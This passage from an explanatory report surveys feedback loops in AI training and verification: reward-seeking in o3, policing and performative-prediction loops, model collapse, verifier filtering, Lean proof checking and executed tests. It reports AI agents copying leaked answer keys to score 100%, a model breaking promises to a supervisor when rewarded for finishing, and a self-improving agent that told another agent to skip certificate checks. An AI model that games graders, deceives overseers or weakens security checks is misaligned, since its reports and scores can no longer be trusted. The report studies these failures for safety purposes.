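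A version without reference solutions, in which the model commented on its own work, did almost as well as the version with the trained verifier. Its first-attempt accuracy over both groups rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, compared with 31.2% with the trained verifier. After 20 rounds of comments and revisions, the difference was larger, at 39.4% against 43.3%. True final answers still determined the reward, so the experiment is good evidence that a model's criticism can make training on outside labels more productive, but it doesn't test whether the criticism could replace those labels.

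### Following what the grader rewards

Training against any grader might also teach a model to adapt to whatever it believes the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested this on versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved during one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, collaborated on the work.

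Ordinary behaviour can't settle the question, because a model that follows the grader and one that follows its developers act alike whenever the two want the same thing. The researchers therefore made them disagree. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented articles and memos according to which the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

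rate of a style when the grader prefers it − rate of that style when the grader prefers the alternative

A positive difference means the model's behaviour follows the grader more than it follows the users. The documents described only preferences, so the copies could not imitate examples of a model obeying a grader.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), covers four stages of training and 14 coding tests. On average, later versions of the model sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. When the documents set two of these other authorities against each other, the results changed much less. Better recall of the documents should have affected all the comparisons, so it is unlikely to explain the trend. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

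Another experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then complete its work only by using that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it learned anything from the documents, so the fine-tuning did not cause its dishonesty. The documents changed how much that dishonesty decreased when the grader rewarded honesty.

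Højmark and colleagues checked the method on two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained until they cheated on coding tests. The preference for the grader's style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one, but only from 2 to 15 in the other. The method also failed on a model deliberately trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The evidence for a rise during ordinary training comes from a single run and mostly short programming tasks.

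The grader in the invented documents was an automated code grader, not specifically a language model, so replacing a judge with executed tests would not necessarily prevent this behaviour. As long as a grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader receives the same reward as one that follows the developers, so the reward does not favour the second.

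## Field evidence: systems that shape the data they are judged on

The researchers in these experiments held back true labels, so they could see when a score diverged from them. An organisation that deploys a system often lacks such labels, because the system's decisions determine which outcomes anyone records. A bank, for example, learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Similarly, if a hiring program wrongly rates graduates of one college as poor workers and the firm hires none of them, its personnel records will never contain a case that contradicts that rating. The program will look accurate if the people the firm does hire work well.

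Such records are external feedback, but they fail the second condition of independence, because the system influences the data behind the check.

### Two districts with equal crime

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studied programs that use past crime records to decide where to send police officers. The officers record the crimes they come across, and the programs use those records to make the next prediction.

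Suppose two districts, A and B, have equal crime. The police start with 60 crime records from A and 40 from B, perhaps because they used to patrol A more. Each day they send one officer to a district chosen at random in proportion to the records, and the officer is equally likely to find a crime in either.

1. The next record comes from A with a probability of 60%, and A then has 61 of 101 records.
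2. It comes from B with a probability of 40%, and A then has 60 of 101.
3. A's expected share is therefore 0.6 × 61/101 + 0.4 × 60/101 = 60.6/101, which is 60%.

The same calculation holds at every later step, so the expected share stays at 60%, although the correct figure is 50%. In any single run, the share drifts before it settles. Ensign and colleagues use a known theorem to show that the final share is random, with a distribution that depends only on the starting records. If there are 60 and 40 records at the start, the final share averages 60%, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. If there are 6 and 4, the average is the same but the standard deviation is about 15 points. Either way, the share hardly moves after thousands of records, and a police department could easily mistake that stability for accuracy. If the officer had chosen a district by coin toss each day,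 the records would have approached an even split.

A rule that always sends the officer to the district with more records does worse. District A has more records from the start, so the officer never visits B and every new record comes from A. After 900 more records, A's share is 960 out of 1,000, or 96%, and it keeps rising towards 100%.

Allocating patrols in proportion to recorded crime can also eventually send nearly all of them to one district if crime rates differ. Ensign and colleagues prove that when a visit finds a crime 10% of the time in one district and 11% in the other, the second district's share of patrols tends to 100%, although allocating them in proportion to actual crime would give it 52%. But if each district starts with 50 records, that share reaches 90% only after more than a trillion records, according to a calculation that ignores chance variation. Over any real period,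 the starting records would affect the allocation more than such a small difference in crime.

The system approaches its limit faster when the differences are larger or when old records are deleted. Ensign and colleagues simulated patrols in Oakland, California, starting from real police records and generating new crimes from estimates of drug use. Each record had a 1% chance of being deleted after every round. Within 1,000 simulated days, all the patrols were going to the district with the most records, which should have received 56.7% of them. Because this was a simulation, it is evidence about how such programs allocate patrols, not about what any police force did.

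Residents' calls reduce the error because they come in whether or not an officer is present. If calls reflect true crime rates and count as much as officers' discoveries, the formula in the paper gives that district about 60% of the patrols, close to the correct share.

### Correcting for where the officers went

Ensign and colleagues correct the records by discarding some of them. A crime found in A is recorded with a probability equal to B's share of visits, and a crime found in B with a probability equal to A's share. If 60% of visits go to A, the police keep 40% of the crimes found there and 60% of those found in B. If a visit to either area finds a crime with probability λ, new records arrive at the same rate from A (0.6 × 0.4 × λ) and B (0.4 × 0.6 × λ), so A's share of visits moves towards 50%. When crime rates differ, the ratio of records from A and B approaches the true ratio of their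 crime rates. Survey statisticians get the same effect by weighting each observation by the inverse of its chance of selection.

The researchers also applied the filter to records entering PredPol, a commercial prediction program, without changing the program. In simulation, PredPol's predictions had varied wildly from run to run, but with the filter they fluctuated around the correct split.

To use the correction, the police must know the probability of a visit to each district, and neither probability can be zero. If officers always go to A, the filter discards every record from A, and there are none from B. The rate at which visits find crime must also reflect how much crime there is. If the districts have equal crime but officers notice 80% of it in A and only 40% in B, A's share of the corrected records will settle at two thirds, and the police won't be able to detect the error from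 those records. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real crime reporting is skewed in ways that could make their correction fail.

The calculation also assumes that patrols do not change how much crime occurs. When a prediction changes the outcome, even a complete and accurate record can mislead.

### Predictions that change the outcome

A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a high interest rate, and the high rate makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, use this example to introduce their term for predictions that influence what they predict. They write D(θ) for the data that appear once people act on a model with settings θ. The model's performative risk is

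PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on D(θ)

A model θ is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on D(θ), the data that results from using θ. The second comparison is unfair to the other models because it scores them on data that arose while θ was in use.

Suppose 20% of a group of borrowers would default at a high interest rate and 10% at a low one. The bank charges the high rate if its model predicts 20% and the low rate if it predicts 10%.

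| | Data under the 20% model | Data under the 10% model |
|---|---|---|
| Share who default | 20% | 10% |
| Average squared error of predicting 20% | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Average squared error of predicting 10% | 0.17 | 0.09 |

A bank that uses the 20% model finds it perfectly calibrated and better than the alternative. But the model's error in use is 0.16, whereas the 10% model's error would have been 0.09 if the bank had used it instead. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) makes the general point, in similar terms, that the data a stable predictor induces cannot refute its optimality. The bank is in much the same position as Roxanne with her fuel gauge, except that all the bank's entries are correct.

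Retraining on fresh data may not help. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes retraining as a loop in which developers optimise the model and its deployment then shifts the data. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, prove that this loop can lead to the worst model available. In a one-number version of their example, θ lies between −1 and 1, using the model makes every data point z equal to 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. The performative risk is therefore −0.25θ², where lower is better. For fixed data, the loss is lowest at θ = z.

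| Stage | Model θ | Data once the model is in use | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| After one retraining | 0.75 | 0.56 | −0.14 |
| After two | 0.56 | 0.42 | −0.08 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Miller and colleagues constructed an example in which each retraining finds the best model for the latest data but makes the result worse. Because they built the example to show this effect, it does not show how often the effect happens. Perdomo and colleagues had proved that stable and optimal models lie close together when the loss function is well behaved and the data respond only weakly to the model. Miller and colleagues reply that the guaranteed limit on the distance between these models can be so large that it rules nothing out.

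Miller and colleagues look for a better model by first estimating how the data respond to different models and then choosing among them. To make that estimate, a bank would have to charge some applicants the lower rate despite a prediction of high risk, and it would lose money if the prediction was right.

Even the performative optimum is only the model with the lowest prediction error on the outcomes it helps produce. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, a coin's bias depends partly on the forecast. With the example's two constants both set to 0.2, the stable model forecasts the likelier side at 75%, and that side comes up 75% of the time. The optimal model forecasts 83%, and that side comes up 77% of the time. Its average squared error is slightly lower, 0.183 against 0.188, because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable. Applied to borrowers, the same objective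 could favour a model that makes their futures easier to predict, whether or not it leaves them better off.

### Models trained on earlier models' output

Language models shape later models' training data because people publish model-written text online and developers collect it for training. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied the damage this can do, which they call model collapse. Later generations of models first lose rare kinds of text. Eventually their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety. Unlike policy collapse, model collapse does not need a reward to drive it.

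Chance alone can eliminate rare subjects when models learn from earlier models' output. Suppose 1% of texts concern some rare subject, and each new model learns from 100 texts by the previous one and copies their frequencies perfectly. There is a 37% chance that the first 100 texts contain nothing on the subject, and then no later model can recover it. If the subject survives, its share changes at random, like the share of records in the policing model, and after enough generations only one kind of text remains. Shumailov and colleagues name two further sources of error: a model may be too simple to represent the data, and training may fail to find the best version of it.

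In the language experiment, the researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia text. They split the text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, which produced an artificial collection of the same size. They then trained the next model on that collection and had it generate another. They measured each model's perplexity on real text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better.

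When training included none of the original text, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. That is a real loss, but the later models were still far better than OPT-125m before any fine-tuning, which had a perplexity of 115. When each generation's training included a random 10% of the original text, the loss was minor. Later models also wrote more of the kind of text that the first model was most likely to produce, and some that it would hardly ever have produced.

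### Keeping the original data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected that most such experiments discard the old data at each generation, while developers usually keep it and add more. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. When each generation learned only from the previous one's output, error on held-out stories rose. When the training set kept the original stories and all earlier output, error stayed level or fell. The larger training set does not explain the difference. When the researchers used a larger set made only of the previous generation's output, the models still got worse, though more slowly.

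GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written those "original" stories. A fixed starting set therefore protected the later models in this experiment, regardless of who wrote it. The held-out stories used to measure the models' error also came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues calculated how the error grows for linear models. If the original data stay in the set, the output of generation n makes up only 1/n of it, and the error it adds falls as 1/n². The added errors therefore grow like the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds about 1.64. The table gives errors as multiples of the first model's error, and the last row gives upper limits.

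| Training data for each new model | 10th model | 100th model |
|---|---|---|
| Latest output only, same amount each time | 10 | 100 |
| Latest output only, growing amount | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Original data and all output so far | 1.55 | 1.63 |

Keeping the original data does not always stop the decline. In models that generate pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly, and later pictures lost details such as glasses.

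Whether that counts as collapse depends on the definition. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers, ranging from any increase in error to an error that grows without limit. In one earlier study, the error of an image generator doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. That study called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that adding data avoids it. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the most alarming forecasts depend on unrealistic conditions but that the loss of rare cases is a serious risk. Two of them also worked on the paper by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, so they are not neutral. Their point about definitions is easy to check, though, and average error can stay level while a model loses uncommon dialects or diseases.

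### Filtering by a verifier

Keeping old data limits the damage but gives the next model little reason to improve. Developers therefore filter the output and train only on what passes. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how good the filter has to be when a model labels examples yes or no. With s for the share of correct labels that the filter accepts and f for the share of wrong ones, the next model learns the right rule if the first model's error rate is below

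s / (s + f)

The threshold is reached when half of the accepted labels are wrong. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 labels wrong, and the filter accepts 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones. It passes 27 correct labels and 21 wrong ones, so most of the accepted labels are correct. If it instead accepts half of the wrong labels, it passes 35 of them, and the next model learns the wrong rule. The switch from success to failure is so abrupt because the result assumes unlimited data and an idealised task. In less ideal conditions, a poor filter would do partial harm.

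Feng and colleagues trained a model to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices, which an ordinary program can calculate exactly. The model's first choice was accurate to within 1% for 20.2% of the matrices. For 60.4%, at least one of 50 candidate answers was that accurate. But when the model used its own probabilities to choose among the 50, its accuracy was 19.2%, so it could produce good answers but not pick them out. A new model trained on 10 million unfiltered outputs did worse than the model that produced them. Training only on outputs that passed a check against the exact eigenvalues nearly doubled the accuracy.

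A stronger model can be worse at selecting training data than the model that generated it. Feng and colleagues had Llama 2 write news summaries, then selected some of them for training. Selecting with a fine-tuned Llama 3, which wrote better summaries, worked about as well as selecting at random. Selecting by Llama 2's own confidence worked better, and the retrained model beat the original. The researchers think this is because confidence picked out easy articles to learn from, including articles that were not in the original training set. The gain therefore does not show that Llama 2 could tell which of its summaries were right.

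Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* that, for linear models, repeated filtering and retraining draws the estimate towards the centre of the verifier's beliefs. A stricter verifier speeds this up but doesn't change where the estimate ends up. Suppose the true value is 10, the model starts at 7, the verifier's beliefs are centred on 12, and each round halves the distance to 12. The estimate moves to 9.5 after one round and 10.75 after two, then continues away from the true value towards 12.

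| Round | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 7 | 3 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 10.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 11.4 | 1.4 |
| Limit | 12 | 2 |

A developer who stopped after one round would report a large success. But developers can't tell when to stop without knowing the true value, as when a model is trained on its own votes.

Yi and colleagues tested the idea on a generator of handwritten digits that started with only 500 real images. In each of 40 rounds, a verifier trained on 60,000 real images selected the most realistic tenth of the output. The final generator scored 21.2 on a measure of distance from real images (lower is better), compared with 17.6 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000. Most of the improvement probably came from the real images that only the verifier was trained on. With verifiers trained on fewer real images, the generator stopped improving early or got worse.

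A filter can also use a physical measurement. Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026), in *Survival is the Only Reward*, had a 7-billion-parameter model write programs to free up storage on simulated computers, and fine-tuned it only on attempts that gained space. In separate tests, the average gain per run rose from about 5 gigabytes to 18 after one round of training and 26 after twelve. Free space is itself a stand-in for anything a computer's owner wants, so their claim that the design makes it impossible to optimise a stand-in for the real goal is too strong. The measurement was sound, but it left out the damage from the model's exploration, which was so bad on some simulated systems that the researchers had to replace them.

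### Loops in production

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running automated improvement loops on commercial work. In each loop, one model rewrites another model's instructions, an evaluation scores the result, and the loop keeps the change unless the score falls. Nine of the ten sets of test cases covered contracts and legal compliance, and one covered software quality. All the models came from one family. Wahi is the sole author and cannot release the systems, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurements.

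In early runs, the agents could open files, and their workspace still held results from earlier evaluations, including the expected answers. Some agents found these files and copied the answers. Runs with copied answers scored 100% on a set of 47 contract cases, while the same set-up scored 68.1% (32 of 47) in a sealed environment without tools or old files. Across six sets of cases, every run with copied answers scored 100%, compared with clean baselines of 35.3% to 88.9%. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also found in August 2026 that agents had tried to learn how they were scored.

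The difference in Wahi's scores may somewhat overstate the cheating, because the sealed environment removed every tool along with the answers, and some agents there kept trying to call the missing tools. But agents almost certainly copied answers. In one of the 47 cases, the answer key wrongly listed a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No honest reading of the contract leads to that answer, yet the exploited runs gave it. Wahi now plants impossible cases so that a perfect score triggers an investigation, though an agent that recognised such a case could escape detection by failing it.

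The software-quality loop tuned a judge to reproduce reference marks for code on a scale of 1 to 5. The judge matched the reference mark exactly for 80% of the 15 software directories used for tuning, but for only 51.9% of all 54 directories. If the 54 include those 15, it matched 12 of the 15 and 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

Part of that drop may come from the reference marks. Senior engineers had marked the 15 directories, while a model tuned to imitate them had marked the other 39. A disagreement on those 39 could therefore be an error by the judge or by the model that marked them. Wahi acknowledges this, and also that most of the test sets have fewer than 20 cases and that each measurement was run only once.

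The same caution applies to the remedy Wahi found most effective, making the judge write its reasons before its mark. Agreement rose from 42.6% to 51.9%, while four earlier revisions of the marking instructions had not improved it. But the first version of the judge had already reached 46.3%, or 25 directories, so the best version matched only three more.

### Errors that the loop turned into instructions

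A wrong label in a fixed test affects only one mark, but in a loop that revises the system to improve its score, it can change the system itself. Wahi's software for importing reviewers' decisions mistakenly recorded some violations as compliant, including a contract that lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the evaluation counted this as an error. The loop then deleted the rules on tax clauses from the agent's instructions, which improved its score but made it worse at the work. The labels had come from people, so using human labels instead of a model judge would not have prevented this.

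Another error came from the scoring program rather than the labels or the judge. An early loop replaced a judge's entire marking guide with a placeholder, and the judge then wrote prose that the program could not read. The program recorded a default of 3 whenever it found no mark. A constant 3 was closer to the human marks than the original judge's marks had been, with an average error of 0.92 points instead of 0.96, so the loop selected the placeholder as the best version of the guide. A person discovered the problem by reading the output.

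In Wahi's later design, a model reviews each proposed change, and simple mechanical rules can overrule it. In about 50 iterations, the system blocked or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had passed both the mechanical rules and the model's review but then lowered the measured pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. These six cases show that reading a change was a poor substitute for testing it. The paper does not give the number of harmless changes the reviewer approved, so the reviewer's error rate can't be calculated from these figures.

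The loops also brought some apparent gains. On the largest set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 cases that the loop did not use. Wahi considers this the only result that supports a claim of general improvement. The support is weak because a 10.5-point gain on 19 cases is two more passes, and rerunning an unchanged test typically changed the result by up to one case.

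### Flaws that pass to later versions

Some systems even revise their own improvement procedure. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) survey this work and warn that when a system can also change its evaluation criteria, a higher score may reflect only a change in what the evaluation measures.

One experiment tested Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both a second agent and its own method of improving that agent. Researchers planted tasks in the system's benchmark that involved websites with self-signed security certificates, which browsers normally refuse to trust. The first agent responded by giving the second a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, and kept doing so after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark.

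## Trials of external checks: proof checkers, executed tests and outside evaluators

The errors in Wahi's loops came from external feedback: a wrong label, a leaked answer key and a scoring program with a badly chosen default. The two conditions of independence therefore apply to proof checkers and tests as well as to judges. Proof checkers come closest to meeting both, but people still have to decide whether the theorem a checker accepted is the one they intended.

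### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To check a step that applies this function, a program only has to confirm that the function takes a proof of A and was given one, which requires no information about what A means.

People and AI models rarely write such expressions in full. They write commands called tactics, such as one that simplifies an equation. A large program called the elaborator expands these into an expression, and a much smaller program, the kernel, checks every step against fixed rules. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* compares the kernel to an auditor, who can confirm that a company's accounts add up without knowing its business. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean,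 tells users that the kernel is the only part they need to trust. A mistake in the elaborator produces a bad expression, which the kernel should reject.

The Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that using a proof checker on a language model's work isn't circular, because language models are statistical, while the checker's kernel follows its rules literally. Their errors should therefore be largely unrelated, since a model tends to go wrong where a false step looks plausible, and the kernel's rules don't depend on plausibility.

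### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Human experts review Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The certification covered four questions.

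| Question | What could have gone wrong | How people checked |
|---|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | It might express something easier than the Riemann hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Parts might be missing or broken | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | It might prove a different theorem under the same name | Two tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement |
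| Is the proof valid? | A bug in the kernel might let a false step through | Several checkers in different programming languages read the exported proof |

The statement predates the proof, so Alpöge and Claude could not have worded it to suit their argument. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes how it was added to Mathlib. The statement fits on one line but relies on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function.

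The checkers read an exported copy of the proof that contained no code to run, so malicious instructions hidden in the 17 million lines could not have tampered with the checkers. Wahi's agents, by contrast, could open the files that held their answers. Xataka also reports that an isolated rebuild at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) matched the export byte for byte, and that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. The axioms matter because a Lean file can declare any statement to be an axiom, including the theorem it is supposed to prove.

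### A false theorem that two checkers accepted

The communities used several checkers because Lean's kernel had accepted a false proof four months earlier. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and it passed the kernel. The conjecture holds that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1.

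*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) describes a flaw in how Lean's kernel checked one kind of nested definition. The kernel built a helper type for the definition, and some arguments dropped out of that type before the kernel had checked them, so an argument of the wrong type could go unnoticed. Someone could use this gap to make the kernel accept a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after they received a report of the bug.

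The same false proof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker written in another programming language. Nanoda examined the argument that the kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug of its own caused it to accept the expression in that position. Nanoda's developers had already fixed the bug in the current version.

If two checkers each accept one false proof in a million and their errors are unrelated, both will accept only one random false proof in a million million. That rate doesn't apply to an AI system that revises a proof until both checkers accept it, because its proofs aren't random and it needs to find only one that exploits both bugs. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. A third checker, lean4lean, would not have helped, because its treatment of these definitions was ported from the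 official kernel and had the same bug.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) took the episode as evidence against second checkers. He knew of no case where one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and compared using one to towing a spare car that turns out not to start either. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI system specialised in cybersecurity had helped find further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. They were found in a deliberate search for bugs, so Paulson could still say that a second checker had not yet saved anyone from a published false theorem.

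Paulson prefers an older design in which only one protected module of the program can create theorems, so nobody needs to store a full proof, which saves a lot of memory. But the people who checked the Riemann proof relied on a stored copy. Without one, they would have had to run the 17 million lines themselves and trust that the code did nothing else.

By October, Lean came with four additional checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, provided that the set theory used in the proof is consistent. Claude wrote both con-leche and this proof under close human supervision. Con-leche later helped to certify a theorem that Claude had helped to prove.

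Con-leche's guarantee comes from the official kernel, which checked the consistency proof, and not from Claude's opinion of its own work, so this is less circular than it looks. If that proof had exploited a bug in the official kernel, the guarantee would be worthless. Checkers written by other people protect against this. Con-leche could also fail because of a bug in its compiler or runtime, so the developers wrote a second version in the programming language Rust and proved that it follows the same algorithm.

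### Stating the right theorem

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example of a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove the statement, so anyone who tried would eventually discover the mistake.

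A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds. Suppose someone formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem restricts a, b and c to positive numbers but writes "for some n ≥ 3" instead of "for all n ≥ 3". The new statement is easy to prove. If a³ + b³ ≠ c³, then n = 3 works. Otherwise c is larger than both a and b, so a⁴ + b⁴ < c(a³ + b³) = c⁴, and n = 4 works. The kernel would correctly accept this proof, and the result could still be reported as a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

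Reading the statement is harder when it depends on new definitions. The company Axiom Math produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the exceptional groups on the list. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture depends on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib.

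Buzzard considers the existence of Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the theorem is stated correctly. The proof is good evidence against a definition that describes the wrong group, because that error would normally leave a real simple group off the list and make the theorem false. But if a definition were loose enough to admit extra groups, the theorem would only be weaker, and the proof would still be valid.

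### OpenAI's papers and their code

Lean code published with a paper does not always check the paper's main theorem. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, and about 45% came with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. Xena notes that OpenAI had not claimed that the code stated the main theorems, only that it went with the papers.

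OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* adds that OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

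The withdrawals are weak evidence that papers with code are more reliable. About 55% of the papers had no code, so three unrelated errors would all have fallen among those papers by chance 17% of the time, and the withdrawn papers shared a single error. A better reason to trust checked theorems is that the kernel would have rejected a step that depended on the wrong sign.

Even when the code proves the main result, it may not follow the argument in the paper. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study of OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Hansen still thinks the code solves the problem, and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs. The kernel's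 check therefore applies to the theorem but not to the written explanation that mathematicians are trying to learn from.

A correct theorem can also prove less than its announcement claims. In October, OpenAI said it had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, part of another of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit objects that the official problem description specifically excludes the kind of existence OpenAI proved. Under that description, a proof that approximations to the theory have some limit is not enough unless other arguments establish what the limit is like. His objection is not to the Lean code but to whether the theorem answers the question, which has to be judged by reading the English description.

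### Executed tests

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. The computer determines the result, so a confident tone or well-written comments can't change it. Test results have also worked as a training reward. He and colleagues credit rewards based on running code, and on matching known answers in mathematics, for recent gains by leading reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5.

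Executed tests can miss an error if none of their inputs trigger it. Suppose a program counts the divisors of a number by finding pairs that multiply to it, such as 1 × 360 and 2 × 180, and counting two divisors for each pair. It correctly gives 24 for 360, but for 36 it counts 6 × 6 as two divisors and gives 10 instead of 9. The program makes this error for every perfect square and no other number, so tests that include no perfect squares would miss it.

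There are 100 perfect squares between 1 and 10,000, so the program is wrong on 1% of those inputs. If a program fails on a share q of inputs, the chance that it passes n random tests is

(1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 1%, the program has a 37% chance of passing 100 random tests. An engineer would need 299 random tests for a 95% chance of exposing the fault, but only one test if they thought to try a perfect square. A Lean proof that the program is correct would have to cover every input, though someone would still have to state correctly what the program should do.

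Training can widen the gap between a policy's pass rate and its true accuracy. Suppose 5% of its programs are correct, 10% are wrong but pass the tests, and 85% fail. With a 0-or-1 reward, the update multiplies the probability of every passing program by the same factor, so there are still two wrong passing programs for each correct one. As training continues, nearly every program passes, but only a third are correct. Training on incomplete tests was still worthwhile, because true accuracy rose from 5% to 33%, but a developer who relied on the pass rate would overstate accuracy by 67 points.

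For some puzzles, such as Game of 24, a test can be complete, so Stechly and colleagues could treat their program's verdicts as true. Simulators fall between complete and incomplete tests, because a program can measure exactly what happens in a simulated world, but someone has to decide how closely that world must resemble the real one.

He and colleagues also trained a model with a reward from self-verification. They report sustained improvement without the collapse they saw when the reward came from confidence or majority votes, and describe the evidence as preliminary. The result is encouraging for tasks that are easy to check, but it is not evidence about executed checks, because the verdicts still came from a model.

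Ordinary text can provide a reward without a judge or a test. In RPT, a method that He and colleagues describe, the model receives a reward for predicting the next token of an existing document, so the document supplies the correct answer, as in pretraining. This makes trillions of tokens usable for rewards. It also rewards the model for reproducing any errors in the documents, because the check compares its predictions with the text rather than the facts.

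Another method, DuPO, has the model reconstruct its input from its output and rewards an accurate reconstruction. For example, a model that translates an English sentence into French might then have to recover the English from the French. The original sentence is a reference that the model cannot alter. But a model that left the sentence in English would recover it perfectly, so this reward needs another check that a translation took place.

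### Selection by an environment

Dodgson and colleagues trained a model on its successful attempts to free storage space. They argue that passing unit tests is not enough and that a behaviour should survive only if it has useful effects. They require a selection signal to be external to the model, follow from its actions and be hard to manipulate. Freed space meets the first two requirements because the computer measures it after the model's program has run.

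Whether it meets the third is less clear. Deleting a duplicate file can free as much space as deleting someone's only copy of a photograph, so someone has to decide in advance which files matter.

The measurement also applies to each attempt as a whole. If an attempt gained space, the researchers credited every prompt and response in it equally, including steps that contributed nothing. They did this partly so that the model would learn long sequences of trial and correction.

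Most of the benefit came from the first round. In one of three lines of models, each version trained on all the data from earlier versions. The researchers tested every version in three separate sets of 100 runs.

| Version | Average space gained per run, in gigabytes | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (untrained) | 5.2 | ± 2.3 |
| 2 | 18.1 | ± 1.5 |
| 5 | 19.9 | ± 4.1 |
| 9 | 20.0 | ± 2.5 |
| 13 | 25.6 | ± 0.9 |

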